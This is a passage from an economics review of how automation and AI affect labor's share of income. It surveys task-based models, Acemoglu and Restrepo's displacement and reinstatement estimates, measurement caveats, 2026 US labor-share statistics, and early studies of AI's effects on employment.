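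Scarce materials such as rare earths could also hold back growth, but that would not necessarily help workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of output to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years. The resource limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually overtakes investment and labor stops being scarce.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers whether physical work could protect labor's share of income. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as grasping objects or walking over rough ground, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's example, thinking and physical work each account for half of output, and physical work takes ten million times as much compute to automate. Machines take over the thinking after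 11.5 years, which leaves labor with half of income. They take over physical work after about 92 years, and labor's share then goes to zero.

The labor share stays positive forever only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, or if compute stops growing. Either condition contradicts one of Restrepo's two premises, so Bara's result shows how much depends on those premises more than it refutes Restrepo. The dates are only illustrative. They come from an example with about 500,000 full-time workers and compute that grows by 22% a year. Doubling the exponential growth rate would end human physical work sooner, in year 46.

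### Weak links

Essential tasks that machines do badly can support labor for a long time, even if it is possible to automate all of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so an abundance of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose production starts with equal amounts of machine and human work, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and a labor share of 50%. If machines then do ten times as much work, total output rises by only about 80%, and labor's share rises to 91% because human work has become scarce relative to machine work. Even infinite machine work would only double output. Better machines therefore raise the labor share, as long as they don't take over new tasks.

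In practice machines spread to other tasks, and most of the growth comes from that spread. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in US private-sector total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950. To make this estimate, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

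In the model's projections, progress is slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. OpenAI's automated intern fits this pattern so far, since people still direct its research.

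This gives workers a different protection from the one Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, and inventions only add new ways of doing them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Workers stay employed without new tasks because machines still do some old tasks badly, which keeps labor scarce. That protection ends when machines take over the last of these old tasks.

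## What the evidence shows about displacement and new tasks

No statistical agency counts the tasks that people and machines do, so economists have to infer displacement and reinstatement from other data. Acemoglu and Restrepo look at the labor shares of individual industries, which automation should lower and new tasks should raise.

After 1850, horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labor on American farms, and labor's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, new jobs appeared in farm-equipment factories, cotton mills and offices, and labor's share in industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Agriculture was then about a third of the economy. If industry had made up all the rest, its gain would have offset the loss on farms and left the overall labor share at about 42%. Activity also moved from farms to industry. If agriculture had shrunk to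 a fifth of this simplified economy, the overall share would have risen to about 47%.

### From balance to decline

In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the same reasoning to the US private sector from 1947 to 2017. They start with total pay per person and separate out the effects of growth in GDP per person and shifts in activity between industries. Within each industry, they then calculate how the labor share should have responded to changes in wages and the cost of capital, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8. They attribute any remaining change in an industry's labor share to a change in task content, and count a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

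Suppose labor's share in an industry falls from 60% to 57% while labor's effective price rises by 10% relative to capital's. At an elasticity of 0.8, the price change alone would have raised the share to about 60.5%. The estimated displacement is therefore the difference between 60.5% and 57%, or about 3.5 percentage points.

| Effect on total pay per person, % a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
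| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Actual growth in total pay per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the first forty years, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out. In the next thirty, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, which reduced labor demand by a cumulative 10%. If the labor share is 60%, that is a loss of about six percentage points. Manufacturing had the fastest displacement, at about 1.1% a year.

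Annual growth in total pay per person was about 1.2 percentage points lower in the second period than in the first. Slower productivity growth accounts for almost three quarters of that drop, so the change in tasks explains less of it. The two causes may be related, because new tasks raise productivity and so-so technologies barely do.

Reinstatement weakened in the later period even though the labor share was falling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheaper labor draws inventors toward new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider two explanations. Automation may have become permanently easier relative to creating new tasks, or incentives may have changed because of the tax bias, the technology industry's focus on automation and a decline in government support for research. They suspect that the decline in research support hurts new tasks most, because new tasks take longer to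 yield returns. They find the incentive explanation more plausible, but the decomposition cannot distinguish between the two.

### How well the method measures tasks

The near tie between displacement and new tasks before 1987 is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the estimated price effects are small, the net change in task content nearly equals the average change in industries' labor shares. Those shares were fairly stable until 1987, so the two effects had to be roughly equal. Errors in the data could produce the same pattern, since they would raise the measured share in some industries and lower it in others. Acemoglu and Restrepo average the changes over five years to limit this problem. But if an industry automates and creates new tasks within the same five years, only the difference is counted, so both effects may be larger than the table's estimates.

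Their comparisons with direct measures of technology are more persuasive. For 1987–2017, they find that task content moved against labor in industries that adopted more robots and in those that began with more routine jobs. They find the same result in a survey of automated equipment in 148 detailed manufacturing industries. Task content moved toward labor in industries whose occupations had more new job titles, or whose workers reported more newly important tasks. The pattern holds after they account for Chinese imports and offshoring (the transfer of work abroad).

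Offshoring does affect the estimates, however. When a firm sends labor-intensive work to another country, labor's share in the US industry falls and the method counts this as displacement, even though people still do the work. There are also no comparable checks for the years before 1987.

Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that changes in market power would distort their results. Suppose a firm pays $60 to workers and $40 for capital, and sells its output for $100. If it gains enough market power to charge $110 for the same output, labor's share drops from 60% to about 55%. The method would count this as displacement even though every worker still does the same tasks. The same error would occur if employers gained the power to pay workers less than the value of what they produce. Ordinary wage bargaining does not cause this problem, as long as firms still choose how many people to hire at the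 agreed wage.

### Other explanations for the falling share

In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) review research offering rival explanations for the decline: technology, globalization, market power, weaker unions and changes in the workforce. They find that, taken together, these studies explain the decline many times over.

They trace part of the problem to studies that compare industries, regions or firms and draw conclusions about the whole economy. Labor's share of income may fall in an industry that installs robots, while its customers spend the money they save on services that employ many people. The comparison captures the loss in that industry but not the gain elsewhere. The same caution applies to Acemoglu and Restrepo's checks, which show that automation goes with a falling labor share but not how much of the national decline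 it caused.

Another possible cause of the fall in labor's share is the growth of intangible capital, such as software and research. Suppose a firm has value added of $100 and pays its workers $70, including $10 for research. If statisticians treat that research as an investment, they count the firm as having also produced $10 worth of knowledge. Its value added becomes $110 and labor's share falls from 70% to 64%, with no change in anyone's job or pay. US statisticians have treated research and development this way since 2013, and they revised the earlier figures to match. As firms do more research, the measured labor share tends to fall.

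Intangible capital makes it hard to separate the effects of market power from those of technology. Automation should raise the income from machines and software, while market power should raise profits above the cost of capital. But the return on a valuable algorithm or brand can look just like excess profit, because such assets have no rental market from which to measure the cost of using them.

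The income of the self-employed is also hard to classify, because a shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave such income out and argue that including it would probably make the decline in labor's share larger.

Karabarbounis (2024) finds in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that labor's share has also fallen in other countries and in a range of industries, so purely American causes, such as the US tax code, are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Automation is a good candidate for a common cause, and the evidence for it is strongest in manufacturing, but how much it contributed to the overall decline remains uncertain.

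### Work that did not exist before

Economists can use new job titles to study new tasks without relying on labor shares. In their 2018 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo link about 60% of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 to occupations in which new titles appeared. In their 2019 paper, they put the figure at about half, counting occupations where "job titles or tasks performed by workers changed".

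New tasks did not necessarily cause all of the jobs counted in either number. Job growth can also lead to new titles, because an occupation with more workers may split into specialties. Many people in an occupation with new titles still do old work.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024) track the job titles that the Census Bureau added to its occupational lists and find that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. To find out where these jobs came from, they compare the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation. A patented technology is likely to automate workers' tasks if the patent's text resembles what they do, and more likely to extend an occupation's work if the text resembles what the occupation produces.

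New job titles appeared more often in occupations whose products the patents extended, and less often in those that the patents automated. Automation has reduced labor demand more strongly since 1980 than before, while the benefit from inventions that extend people's work has not grown. This agrees with the 2019 decomposition and comes from different data, so it is some of the best evidence that the balance shifted toward displacement.

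Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paying factory and clerical jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. New tasks can therefore support labor's total income without helping the people whose jobs were automated.

All this history comes from a time when machines could not learn most new tasks soon after people invented them, so it is a weaker guide to who will do the new work that AI creates.

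### The record low of 2026

Labor's share of output in US nonfarm business fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The first estimate, 52.9%, was already the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, Nordqvist noted in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026). Crosby reports in *A new low for American workers* (2026) that the share was 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026.

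Much of this decline came before generative AI. Karabarbounis finds that by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, labor's share of US income was already at its lowest since the Great Depression.

The latest drop also does not look like a simple case of automation. In its first estimate for the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that productivity rose at an annual rate of only 1.4%. Hourly compensation rose by 2.7% before inflation but fell by 3.1% after it, implying that consumer prices rose at a rate of about 6%. Labor's share falls whenever the price of output rises faster than the labor cost of producing it, so a burst of inflation can lower the share even if no tasks move from workers to machines. Corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter, according to Crosby.

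In the third quarter, by contrast, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and unit labor costs, the labor cost of each unit of output, fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The labor share must therefore have fallen again unless firms' prices fell at least as fast. If those prices rose at an annual rate of 3%, for instance, the share dropped to about 52.3%. One would expect productivity to grow faster if AI were taking over tasks, but a single quarter is weak evidence because productivity figures are volatile.

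Another third-quarter figure is lower still, with employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income.

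The two statistics measure different things, so the three-point difference between them does not mean that labor's share fell by that much in one quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers nonfarm businesses and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay for their work. The Commerce Department figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' compensation. Its total also includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which lowers the measured share because almost none of it goes to labor. Including government raises the share, because most of government's recorded value added is pay.

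A modest effect of AI would be hard to detect in either measure. The labor share in the nonfarm business sector has fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simplest version of the task model, if AI automates 5% of tasks over a decade, as Acemoglu predicted, and no new tasks appear, the share falls by 0.5 percentage points a year. A decline of that size could be a continuation of the existing trend or an effect of AI that had replaced it, and the share would fall at about the same rate in both cases.

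### What AI has done to jobs so far

In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones, and warned that disruption could become serious if firms adopted AI quickly. In the same speech, he mentioned evidence that AI was raising demand in some sectors and "even creating new occupations", as IANS's *US* (2026) reported.

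Employers are blaming AI for more layoffs. They attributed 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026 to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). But the cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal less than one in a thousand US jobs, and only 1,265 of them came in October. Announcements are also an unreliable measure of displacement, because a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, or may stop hiring without announcing it.

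A hiring slowdown would affect young workers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) study records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They find that after late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

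As the task model predicts, junior employment fell most where people mainly used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. The three economists compare workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot easily explain the result. Other changes that hit junior staff hardest, such as cuts after the pandemic hiring boom, are harder to rule out. A fall in junior employment also does not show that labor's total income fell, since experienced workers may have gained.

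*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) finds much smaller effects in Denmark. It links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, AI chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time. These results describe chatbots up to 2024, which could not carry out long tasks by themselves as the AI agents of 2026 can.

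The Danish survey also found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including people who did not use the tools themselves. Some wrote prompts or checked AI output, and teachers tried to work out whether students had used ChatGPT for their homework. Checking homework for AI use adds little to what a school produces, and better AI could take over much of the work of writing prompts and checking output.
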